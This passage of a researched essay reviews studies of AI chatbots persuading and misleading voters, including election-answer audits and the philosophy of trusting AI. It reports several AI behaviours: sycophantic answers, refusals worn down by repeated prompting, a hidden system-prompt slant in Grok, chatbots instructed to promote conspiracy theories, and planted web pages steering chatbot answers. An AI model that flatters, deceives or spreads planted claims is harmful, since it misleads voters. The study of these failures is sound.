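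### The same words under different names

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) kept the text of each message the same and changed only its label. They gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The label told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message and others that a human policy expert did. The rest saw no label.

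Nearly everyone believed the label they saw (95% for the AI label and 89% for the human one). Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points. The labels had no significant effect on this increase, on how accurate people thought the message was, or on whether they would share it.

These results don't rule out a modest effect. Messages with the AI label moved people an estimated 1.0 point less than those with the human label, but the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more. The AI label could therefore reduce a message's usual effect by up to about 30% compared with the human expert label, and by up to about 18% compared with no label, which is what readers would otherwise see. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people had firm views on, to make any effect of the labels easier to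 detect. Readers might treat labels differently on a subject where more people have firm views, such as rent control.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Esther Boissin and colleagues had a language model argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The conversations reduced people's confidence in the belief by about the same amount whether the researchers had introduced the model as a human expert or as an AI.

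*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment on whether ChatGPT persuades people because they see it as unusually knowledgeable or neutral. If so, people should change their minds more when they know they are talking to it. Participants had a short conversation with GPT-4o about a false or unsupported political belief, and the researchers told each of them that their partner was ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. Overall, 29% switched to a more accurate belief. Participants changed their beliefs more when told that their partner was a human expert, but not when told that it was ChatGPT.

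Goel's result is evidence against the idea that people believe chatbots because they think machines are objective. It also differs from Boissin's, since a human expert's name increased persuasion in only one of the two experiments. The topics may explain the difference. Goel's participants discussed beliefs that divide American parties, and Republicans did not shift on two of these, the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

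None of these experiments shows that persuasion works without trust. Suppose the Redwood City voter reads that 12 of 16 studies found that rent control reduced rental housing. Unless she looks the studies up, she has to take the author's word for it. If she trusts an "expert AI model" and a "human policy expert" about equally, swapping the labels won't change how much she is persuaded, even if trust is the only reason she is persuaded at all. Comparing the labels shows that it matters little whether people think an AI or a human is speaking. To show how much trust matters, researchers need to test a source that people distrust.

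### Why a charge of bias does more than a label

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the stronger partisan notice cut persuasion by 28%, while a general notice about AI bias had no detectable effect.

Bovens and Hartmann's model may explain why a charge of partisan bias might work where a label doesn't. Suppose the voter thinks it 50% likely that Measure E would reduce rental housing and 50% likely that the chatbot is reliable, and she expects an unreliable chatbot to make this claim half the time. If the chatbot makes the claim, her confidence in it should rise from 50% to 75%. A label saying an AI wrote the answer gives her no reason to change these numbers, unless she already thinks worse of AIs than of people.

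Now suppose she reads that the chatbot favours the party that opposes rent control. An unreliable chatbot with that bias would make the claim almost regardless of the evidence, say 90% of the time. Hearing the claim should then raise her belief only to 68%. The accusation reduces the claim's effect on her belief from 25 percentage points to 18, or by 29%, even though she still thinks the chatbot is 50% likely to be reliable. (The numbers are invented, so the closeness to the experiment's 28% is a coincidence.) A general warning does less because it doesn't tell her which claims a biased chatbot would be likely to make, and so which ones to discount.

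AI labels and charges of bias may differ less in their effects than they seem to. Gallegos and colleagues' results are consistent with an AI label reducing persuasion by nearly 30% compared with a human expert's name, about as much as the partisan notice did. The experiments also used different subjects, and the partisan notices may have worked by making people defend their side. A single experiment testing both labels and charges of bias on the same messages, with human as well as AI authors, would allow a fairer comparison.

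Even so, most of the chatbot's effect survived the charge of bias. One reason could be that people can judge some arguments without trusting whoever makes them. If a chatbot says that a cap on older flats doesn't lower the rent of new ones, a voter can see for herself whether this makes sense. But if it gives her a count of studies, she has to rely on it to report the count honestly. A charge of bias should therefore weaken arguments that depend on facts she can't check more than arguments whose reasoning she can follow.

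When Jones and colleagues gave students puzzles, a one-line answer from an AI changed the students' minds about two-fifths as often as a conversation did. This gives a rough idea of how much an AI can persuade people without giving reasons, but the proportion could be quite different for a policy question about rents.

### From paid conversations to votes

People in these experiments paid more attention than most voters would. In the contests with human experts, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants earned about £12 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such long exchanges are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that people who would never sign up for one might respond differently. This objection is strongest for a campaign that sends unwanted messages to strangers, and weaker for the Redwood City voter, who started the conversation herself and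 wants to know the answer.

The chatbots in the experiments were instructed to change people's minds, but the one a citizen opens probably has no such instructions. The experiments therefore show what an operator could do with a chatbot, rather than what an ordinary chatbot does by default.

Few voters would have such a conversation, which limits its effect on a vote. Measure E lost by about 57% to 43%. Suppose that 8% of its opponents, the share of American adults who were using chatbots for election information, had talked to an AI built to promote it, and that 48% of them had switched sides, as in the contests with human experts. The 48% may overstate the AI's effect, because some of those participants might have changed their minds anyway. Even so, the measure would have lost by about 55% to 45%. For it to pass, the AI would have had to talk to about a quarter of its opponents. A much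 smaller number could decide a close vote, though both sides might use persuasive chatbots, whose effects would partly cancel out.

The effects also fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Roughly a third of the effect in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* lasted more than a month. In the longest follow-up, participants in the contests with human experts rated the same policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations.

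| Effect on the people who returned (points) | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (could be due to chance) |

To change people's general view of housing policy, an AI would have to talk to them repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. But someone who asks a chatbot the weekend before an election will probably vote while most of that conversation's effect remains.

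All these ratings are self-reports, and participants may have moved a slider because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this is a hard way to explain effects that last for months. Their argument applies best to the small part of the effect that lasted. A participant who wanted to please the researchers in October might not remember to do so the following September, so some of the effect that faded may never have been a real change of mind.

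Their fourth experiment measured behaviour instead. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. Compared with a control group, people gave 21.3p more after talking to Claude and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser. When the researchers offered them another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

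Giving away part of an unexpected pound is easy, and a good cause has no opposing campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, which found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be unrelated, and that conversations full of information did less to get people to take political action. A chatbot that lowers the voter's rating of rent control by 10 points may therefore not change her vote on Measure E, particularly if she was already firmly on one side.

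## How citizens are deceived by AI sources

A chatbot that changes a voter's mind about rent control may use true statements, false ones or both. If she comes to believe something false about Measure E, the cause could be unintentional error, built-in slant, true statements chosen selectively or deliberate deception.

A chatbot makes an honest error if it tells her that the measure covers single-family homes because it has confused Redwood City's ordinance with another city's. A slant can also develop without anyone planning it, if training leaves a chatbot with a habit of describing rent caps mainly in terms of the homes that won't be built, or mainly in terms of the families who can stay. Its answers will then lean the same way whoever asks.

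Selective truth misleads by omission, without any false statements. Of the 16 studies of rental supply on the IEA's list, 12 found a fall and four did not. A chatbot that described only those four would mislead the voter, and so would one that described the 12 but omitted the evidence that tenants in controlled homes pay less. In deliberate deception, someone sets out to give her a false belief. A landlords' association might instruct its own chatbot to say falsely that the measure would cap the rent on her single-family house, or publish a page saying so and hope that other companies' chatbots repeat it.

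These categories overlap, because selective truth describes what an answer contains and the others describe how it was produced. A one-sided list of studies could come from training, from a campaign's instructions, or from a web search that happened to return four one-sided pages. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments couldn't tell whether wrong answers were mistakes or the result of instructions to mislead, even after seeing the correct answers.

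### Whether a chatbot can deceive anyone

The philosopher James Mahon sets out the traditional definition of deception in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to believe something that one knows or believes to be false. Under this definition, a chatbot can deceive only if it has beliefs and intentions. In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that the chatbot's falsehoods are not lies but bullshit, Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. A liar must keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a language model produces plausible text whether or not it is true.

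Other philosophers define deception by what a signal does. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of other species and eat the males that respond. In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms counts this as deception because the flash misinforms the male and benefits the female, even though she doesn't intend to create a false belief. *AI Deception* (2024), by Peter Park and colleagues, similarly defines deception by machines as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A sycophantic chatbot could meet this definition if, because its training rewarded answers people liked, it told tenants that a rent cap won't reduce the supply of rental housing and told landlords that it will. At least one group would get a false belief from an answer that served to win its approval.

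A drawback of the functional definition is that it can classify a company as a deceiver even if the company never wanted to mislead anyone and didn't know that its training rewarded flattery. The traditional definition is too lenient toward a company that preferred not to find out, though we could still call that company negligent.

The two definitions give the same answer in most of the voter's cases. Under both, a wrong election date is not deception unless the error serves some purpose. If the landlords' association gives the chatbot false instructions, the association deceives her under both definitions, whether or not the chatbot has beliefs or intentions. The definitions differ on sycophancy and some built-in slants, where the falsehoods follow a pattern that serves some end but no person chose them.

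### Audits of election answers

Honest error is the easiest of the four to measure, because many questions about elections have answers in the law. Several organisations tested chatbots on such questions before the 2026 elections.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, questioned the major chatbots while posing as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. Its report, quoted in Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), found a factual error in one of every three answers and broken links or misleading citations in one of three. On 27 March 2026, the British think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika for *Electoral Hallucinations*. Robinson's *The New Election Threat* says that Demos asked each service 75 questions about three Scottish constituencies,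 and that 34.1% of the answers contained errors. Some answers included invented candidates and scandals.

The largest of these audits with published methods comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten American states, in English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Fifteen of the questions were ordinary, such as whether people can vote by mail. The other five contained a false or misleading claim.

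States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested only ChatGPT and Google's AI answers, with questions about registration, polling places, candidates and similar topics. An ongoing study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good covers seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports the study's results for October.

| Audit | Answers tested | Share with a factual error |
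|---|---|---|
| Demos | Five services on Scottish constituencies | 34.1% |
| Brennan Center | Major chatbots on election conspiracy theories | about 33% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Six models, ordinary questions in English | 12% (inaccurate or outdated) |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Seven chatbots on candidates and voting | 5.1% (clear errors) |
| States United | ChatGPT and Google AI, early 2026 | 0% |

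These figures don't measure the same thing. Long answers are more likely than short ones to contain at least one error. If each statement has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with 20 statements has a one-in-three chance of containing an error (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33). Error rates also depend on which services are tested. Replika, which few people would consult about an election, made errors in 56.4% of its answers in the Demos test. Without it, the overall rate would have been about 29%, assuming each service gave roughly the same number of answers.

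The 0% needs to be interpreted as carefully as the 34.1%. In late 2025 States United had found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. But the second round covered three states instead of six, and partway through it Google began replacing its written answers about elections with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which are unlikely to give a wrong deadline. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, but this was not counted as an error.

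Omissions can keep someone from voting, just as false statements can. In de la Fuente and colleagues' audit, another 16% of the English answers got the core right but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. Only 55% of answers to the same questions in Spanish were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English, and most of the difference came from omissions. The models also shared some mistakes. Each of the six, in at least one language, wrongly told Pennsylvanians that officials could reject a postal ballot just because its envelope had a missing or incorrect date, which a court had ruled out in 2025. Voters who compared several chatbots could therefore have received the same wrong answer from all of them.

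NPR reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about a third of the questions about voting. It gave one questioner registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the true ones, which could lead someone to register too late. Anthropic objected that the researchers had run some of their tests through the model's API, where some safeguards may be inactive. The researchers replied that they had compared the API with the public website and found similar results.

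In 2024, election officials and other testers judged answers from five AI models. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that they rated more than 60% of the answers from Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral inaccurate, and nearly half of Claude's. Chatbots have probably improved since then, but later testing used different questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

For the Redwood City voter, the audits apply most directly to questions such as when the polls close. She can check such facts on an official website, although ChatGPT mentioned a state's election site in only 39.4% of its answers to States United. The audits don't apply to the value judgments in her decision.

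### Advice on how to vote

Researchers can test voting advice if they supply the voter's values themselves. They describe a voter whose opinions match one party's programme exactly, ask the chatbot which party suits her, and check whether it names that party.

Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, by giving them profiles of voters who agreed with particular parties. The Netherlands has more than a dozen parties in parliament, but in 56% of cases the chatbots recommended either Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom or the alliance of GreenLeft and Labour, according to the technology site Digital Trends.

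The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), an advocacy group, ran a similar test before Hungary's April 2026 election and describes the full method in *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026). The researchers took the positions of five parties from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice tool, and pasted each set into the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini as the user's own views. One prompt ended "Please advise me. Who should I vote for?" The other asked what percentage of the views matched each party. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 200 answers. The preliminary results for the first prompt cover the two main rivals, the governing party Fidesz and the opposition party Tisza.

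| Share of ten runs that identified the matching party as the best fit | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Voter who agrees with Fidesz | 50% | 100% |
| Voter who agrees with Tisza | 0% | 10% |

ChatGPT mentioned Tisza in only two of the ten answers to people who agreed with the party completely, and it often directed them to a small party that was unlikely to enter parliament. Simon points out in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that Tisza went on to win two-thirds of the seats.

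The researchers found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the chatbots on the government's behalf, though a Hungarian who saw this table might well suspect it. According to Digital Trends, they considered more ordinary explanations, including gaps in the training data and the speed of Tisza's rise after 2024. They also found that 96% of the answers named at least one party that wasn't on the ballot, which fits outdated information better than favouritism. Unintentional errors can therefore consistently favour one side, and they harm someone deciding how to vote as much as a deliberate slant of the same size.

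Liberties also objects that the chatbots ignored tactical voting and treated every issue as equally important. That complaint also applies to many voting advice tools. The tools' advantage over chatbots is their published method, which compares the user's answers with each party's position item by item and always produces the same result from the same answers. ChatGPT put one voter's match with the Hungarian Socialists at 25–35% in one run and 60–70% in another.

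Someone still has to choose the content of a curated tool. In 2009, Stefaan Walgrave, Michiel Nuytemans and Koen Pepermans simulated a Belgian voting tool with many different sets of statements and found that the choice of statements considerably affected which parties it recommended. The nearest equivalent for a city ballot measure in California is the official voter guide, which usually prints an analysis by the city's attorney alongside arguments from both campaigns. The guide is less convenient than a chatbot and can't answer questions, but every voter in the city gets the same text and both sides can complain about it.

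Chatbots often decline to give advice at first, then give it when pressed. NPR asked Claude, ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI about races in New York, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative. All five initially refused to recommend candidates. Posing as the liberal, NPR then wrote that she was in a hurry and wanted a quick list of the most left-leaning candidates, particularly on abortion. After two or three such prompts, every chatbot but Gemini produced lists. Researchers at Innovating for the Public Good call this behavior "leaky refusals".

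The chatbots may not have done anything wrong here, because which candidate is furthest left on abortion is largely a factual question and the voter had supplied the values. The refusal does more harm when the list that follows is bad. Liberties suggests that an opening disclaimer makes the rest of the answer seem more careful, so the Hungarian who read that no exact match was possible and then saw percentages may have trusted them more.

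### Slant and the tests for it

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for slant by asking them more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. However, the Americans who rated answers for Westwood and colleagues had judged models from xAI, which makes Grok, to be left-leaning. The two tests used different questions, models and judges, so neither result refutes the other, but the disagreement shows how much measured slant depends on who measures it.

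Chatbots can also show slant by accepting one side's claims more readily than the other's. Before the Hungarian election, researchers asked four chatbots questions that contained false or misleading campaign messages. EDMO's *Before and after the Hungarian elections*, from a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, reports that Grok repeated some of Fidesz's message in five of eight answers, while ChatGPT and Copilot never did. Copilot did worst on Tisza's messages, making errors in five answers. Eight questions are too few to support firm conclusions, but the results give no sign of a single political bias common to all chatbots.

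Developers test their own models for balance. For *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests that approached the same topic from opposite political sides. Another model graded whether both requests in a pair received equally thorough and engaged answers. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95% of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97%, GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%. OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, with wordings that ranged from neutral to heavily partisan, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias.

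OpenAI's figure sounds better than it is, because it counts all responses and most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's test asks for one side's case at a time, but a chatbot could write equally good essays for and against rent control and still lean one way when someone asks neutrally what Measure E would do. Campbell Brown, Forum AI's chief executive, complained to The Straits Times that the companies are "essentially grading their own homework". But Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, so its results need independent checking too.

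### Chatbots instructed to mislead

In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Thomas Costello and colleagues tested how well a chatbot can deceive people when instructed to argue for false claims. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it.

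A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised people's belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against them. The ordinary version did nearly the same, so OpenAI's safeguards offered little protection. People also liked the chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory more than the one that debunked it, and it raised their trust in AI more. However, a second, corrective conversation undid the new beliefs, and instructing the chatbot to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories.

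In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change Their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (2025), Valdemar Danry and colleagues had 589 people judge 20 items each, many of them news headlines, and then see an AI's verdict on whether each was true. A false verdict misled people more when it came with a deceptive explanation than when it stood alone. Deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. Part of that difference may arise because honest explanations often support what readers already think, which leaves less to change. People found explanations with invalid logic less credible, but they had trouble detecting false facts.

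An AI source can deceive people through its choice of subject alone. Fisher and colleagues built biased chatbots by giving ChatGPT instructions that participants couldn't see, such as to respond as a radical right-wing Republican. In one conversation during the budget task, the conservative chatbot shifted the discussion from education and welfare to veterans and public safety. A participant could have checked every sentence about veterans without noticing that education and welfare were missing.

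Such instructions have appeared outside the laboratory. In February 2025, Grok users discovered that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that claimed Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company removed the instruction. Users were able to find it because Grok revealed its system prompt when asked, which not every chatbot will do.

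### Whether truth has an advantage

Costello and colleagues' main result suggests that an honest adviser does not have an easier job than a deceptive one, even with the evidence on its side, at least for people who begin undecided. This fits what Jones and colleagues found with their puzzles.

Making a chatbot more persuasive may make it less accurate. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 30% of the factual claims made by the chatbots they expected to be most persuasive were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions. Because these chatbots also made more claims, an average conversation with one contained roughly 6.6 false claims instead of 0.9.

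Yet people who talked to the more persuasive chatbots also heard about 15 true claims instead of 5, and the false claims may not have added to the chatbots' persuasiveness. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it produced slightly more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. It is more likely that the persuasive chatbots made more false claims because a model told to keep supplying facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, a campaign that asks for a persuasive chatbot could deceive thousands of voters even if it never asks for false claims.

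In election experiments in three countries, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots made more inaccurate claims in each country when arguing for the right-leaning candidate. The researchers had asked for persuasion on both sides, so the difference came from the models or their training text.

However, there is good evidence that ordinary chatbots resist falsehoods that come from the user. Every chatbot in the Brennan Center's study disputed every election conspiracy theory, even after repeated challenges. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the report, told Hendrix that this surprised him because he had expected the chatbots to put flattery ahead of the facts. They did flatter users, for instance by praising their patriotism, but still presented the facts. De la Fuente and colleagues found that the six models they studied refuted 91% of the misleading claims in English and affirmed about 1%.

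These results are compatible with Costello's. A user who believes a conspiracy theory argues with the chatbot, whereas an operator can instruct it to promote one. The models in the 2026 audits were also newer than GPT-4o. The audits mostly tested famous theories that journalists had debunked for years, and the models did worse on vaguer or less familiar claims. Only one of the six refuted a claim about ballot collection in North Carolina. A false rumour about Redwood City's rent ordinance would be more like that claim than like the famous theories.

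### Planted pages

Someone who doesn't control a chatbot can still change its answers by changing the text it draws on. A BBC journalist spent about 20 minutes writing a blog post in which he declared himself the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter. Digital Trends reports that within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating parts of the story, though Claude was not.

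The prank worked because no other page covered the subject. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue call such gaps data voids, and a local ballot measure comes close to being one. Hundreds of studies discuss rent control, but perhaps only a few dozen pages discuss Measure E, and fewer cover how it would apply to a particular kind of building. If a campaign put up several pages on that point under different names, a chatbot might present them as several sources that agree, even though, like Goldman's disciple and his master, they would not be independent.

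Campaigns have started to write for chatbots, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in Missouri, found that chatbots hardly mentioned his priorities. He added a page of questions and answers to his website, and the chatbots soon began to include his policy goals when describing him. If the page was accurate, this isn't deception, and voters may have learned something. But Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that an answer about a candidate may simply reflect "who worked hardest to get into it".

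Foreign governments plant material too. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with the rating company NewsGuard, which used 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did well, but some search engines' AI summaries did worse. AI tools have more trouble with stories that have just appeared. In late October 2026 a video, probably altered with AI, showed a supposed former student making an unfounded accusation against James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Google's AI Overviews, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the accusation when NewsGuard asked about it. After fact-checkers published their findings, the same tools cited them. Microsoft explained that little reliable information had existed at first. A few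 days is quick for a correction by most standards, but in late October many people vote before it appears.

NewsGuard's regular tests suggest that chatbots repeated false claims more often as they became more willing to answer. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over that year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they did answer, the rate rose from about 26% to 35%, so roughly half of the apparent decline in reliability came from answering questions they would once have refused.

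None of these cases shows that planted material changed an election. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the widespread AI manipulation predicted for the elections of 2023 and 2024 did not happen. Far fewer people were asking chatbots about politics then, so the paper is better evidence about fake videos and targeted advertisements than about planted answers.

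Google has since extended its spam rules to cover attempts to distort its AI answers. These rules may catch pages that invent hot-dog champions or hide instructions for AI systems. They are less likely to catch a landlords' association that publishes an accurate page about the 12 studies in which the supply of rental housing fell but omits what happened to tenants' rents.

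## How trust in an AI differs from trust in a human expert

A voter who learns that a chatbot misled her about a ballot measure may feel that someone has let her down, though it is hard to say who. If an economist had misled her, she would blame the economist. Philosophers disagree about whether she could have trusted the chatbot at all, and the answer affects who owes her an explanation.

### Relying without trusting

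Many philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the well-known example of Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. Baier thought the extra element was goodwill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, this view implies that if you rely on someone only because you expect them to act selfishly, you don't trust them.

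Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment. She imagined a colleague who reliably brings too much lunch to work. Someone who plans to eat the leftovers relies on him, but he never undertook to feed anyone, so he betrays nobody on the day he brings less. For Hawley, trusting someone means believing that she has a commitment and relying on her to meet it. This suits professional advice. A voter can trust the city attorney's account of an ordinance without thinking he is fond of her, because explaining it is his job. (Hawley's account has critics too. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, argues against it and then suggests a repair.)

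Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses both ideas to argue that nobody can trust an AI:

1. Trusting an adviser means expecting it to act out of goodwill or because it recognises an obligation, so that it could betray you.
2. Only something that can care about people, or be responsible for what it does, can act for those reasons or betray anyone.
3. AI systems can't care about people and aren't responsible for what they do.
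4. Therefore people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them.

Ryan argues that trust is more than a prediction about how someone will behave. He accepts that people can be confident in an AI, that it can be competent, and that they can be vulnerable to its mistakes. These three conditions are enough for trust on what he calls the rational account, which treats trust as only a prediction. Against this account, he uses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can rely on him, but it would be odd to say they trust him.

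This dispute is partly about the meaning of the word "trust". Mark Coeckelbergh has argued that people can have a kind of "quasi-trust" in machines that seem like social partners, which Ryan calls misplaced trust. Both can agree that a voter may believe a chatbot means well, but Ryan argues that this belief would be mistaken.

Ryan wrote before today's chatbots existed and limited his argument to AI built for specific tasks. Chatbots now do far more, but the argument depends on AI's lack of feelings and responsibility, so greater skill doesn't refute it. Someone who believed that chatbots have feelings could reject part of it, but feelings alone would not make a chatbot responsible for a wrong answer about rents.

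### AI as an authority

Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that some AI systems are "artificial epistemic authorities". An epistemic authority is a source whose better position to know gives someone else a reason to believe it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, makes a similar case, using a definition by Christoph Jäger:

1. An adviser is an authority for someone on a subject if it is much better placed than she is to find the truth, is able and prepared to help her find it, and she correctly believes this.
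2. An adviser can meet these conditions without having beliefs or intentions.
3. Some AI systems meet them on some subjects, such as reading medical scans.
4. Therefore some AI systems are epistemic authorities for some of their users.

The controversial claim is that an authority needs no beliefs. Goldman holds that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgments. Lange finds it obvious that AI systems already serve as authorities, so he takes their lack of beliefs as a reason to reject definitions like Goldman's. His argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't find this obvious. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that an AI can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, points out that the usual definition of testimony raises the same difficulty, because it requires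 an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack.

Ryan and Hauswald can both be right, because a voter could treat a chatbot as an authority on the text of the ordinance and still only rely on it, as she relies on a dictionary. Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, similarly argues that people should assess language models for credibility rather than trustworthiness. Ryan and Hauswald conflict only if believing a source you can't check requires trust. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, reports that philosophers largely accept that it does when scientists depend on each other's work. On that view, scientists need colleagues who can answer for what they do, and an opaque AI can't take a colleague's place.

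If a chatbot is an authority, the voter still has to decide how far to defer to it. Linda Zagzebski argues that a human authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons, a view called preemptionism. Suppose the voter is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions on housing, the chatbot is right about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chatbot is right 73% of the time (0.32 ÷ 0.44), so she does better by deferring to it. But discarding her own view wastes information. When they agree, there is an 86% chance that they are right, while a strict preemptionist would still put the chance at 80%. And if she is right about 90% of questions concerning her own building, and the chatbot is still right about 80%, the chatbot is right in only 31% of their disagreements about it. A preemptionist could reply that the chatbot is no authority on her building, but then she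 needs a way to tell which questions it is an authority on.

Lange would have her count the chatbot's answer as one reason among others. She should hold back from deferring if

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system,
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors,
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or
- she has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

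A chatbot's account of the ordinance might pass these tests. Its forecast of rental supply fails at least one, since economists disagree, and its advice on how to vote depends on values that nobody can validate. Lange draws his examples from medicine and finance, where someone usually learns the right answer later. His rules would rarely allow a voter to simply defer to a chatbot on contested policy questions.

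Lange also thinks AI systems are riskier authorities than people because they show no hesitation or self-doubt and no reasoning that users can follow. This describes a program that labels X-rays better than a chatbot, which gives reasons at length and can express doubt if its developers want it to. But the reasons a chatbot gives a voter may not be what produced its answer.

### Who has let the voter down

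Suppose the voter rents a condominium and asks a chatbot whether Measure E would cap her rent. It says yes, so she votes for the measure. The answer was false because state law exempts condominiums. In Ryan's view, the chatbot has disappointed her, as a broken lift would, but it hasn't betrayed her. Whether any person or company has let her down depends on what went wrong.

| Why the chatbot was wrong | Who has let her down |
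|---|---|
| It confused the ordinance with another city's | The developer, if it promised more accuracy than it delivered |
| A tenants' campaign ran the chatbot and told it to say this | The campaign |
| It repeated a false page that a campaign had published | The campaign, and perhaps the developer for weak screening |
| She had said she hoped for a cap, and its training rewarded pleasing answers | The developer, if it knew or should have known about the flattery |

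On Hawley's account, the developer's share is hard to settle because developers commit to different things. ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes, so OpenAI has committed to less than a lawyer who gives a client an opinion. xAI advertises unbiased answers, so it has committed to more, and its users can hold it to that claim.

On the authority view, the first question is whether the chatbot was generally reliable about local housing law. If it was, the voter deferred sensibly and was unlucky, like the patient of a good doctor who makes a rare mistake. If it wasn't, it was never an authority on the subject, and she was wrong to treat it as one. This view explains when she should have believed the answer, but explaining whom she may blame requires something like Ryan's argument.

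Andreas Matthias has argued that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that companies shouldn't escape responsibility because their products behave in ways they didn't design, and that carmakers already accept it for self-driving vehicles. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. That customer could point to the extra money he had paid for his tickets. A voter misled by an AI adviser would find it much harder to get a remedy, even if everyone agreed that the developer was at fault, because a wasted vote has no price.

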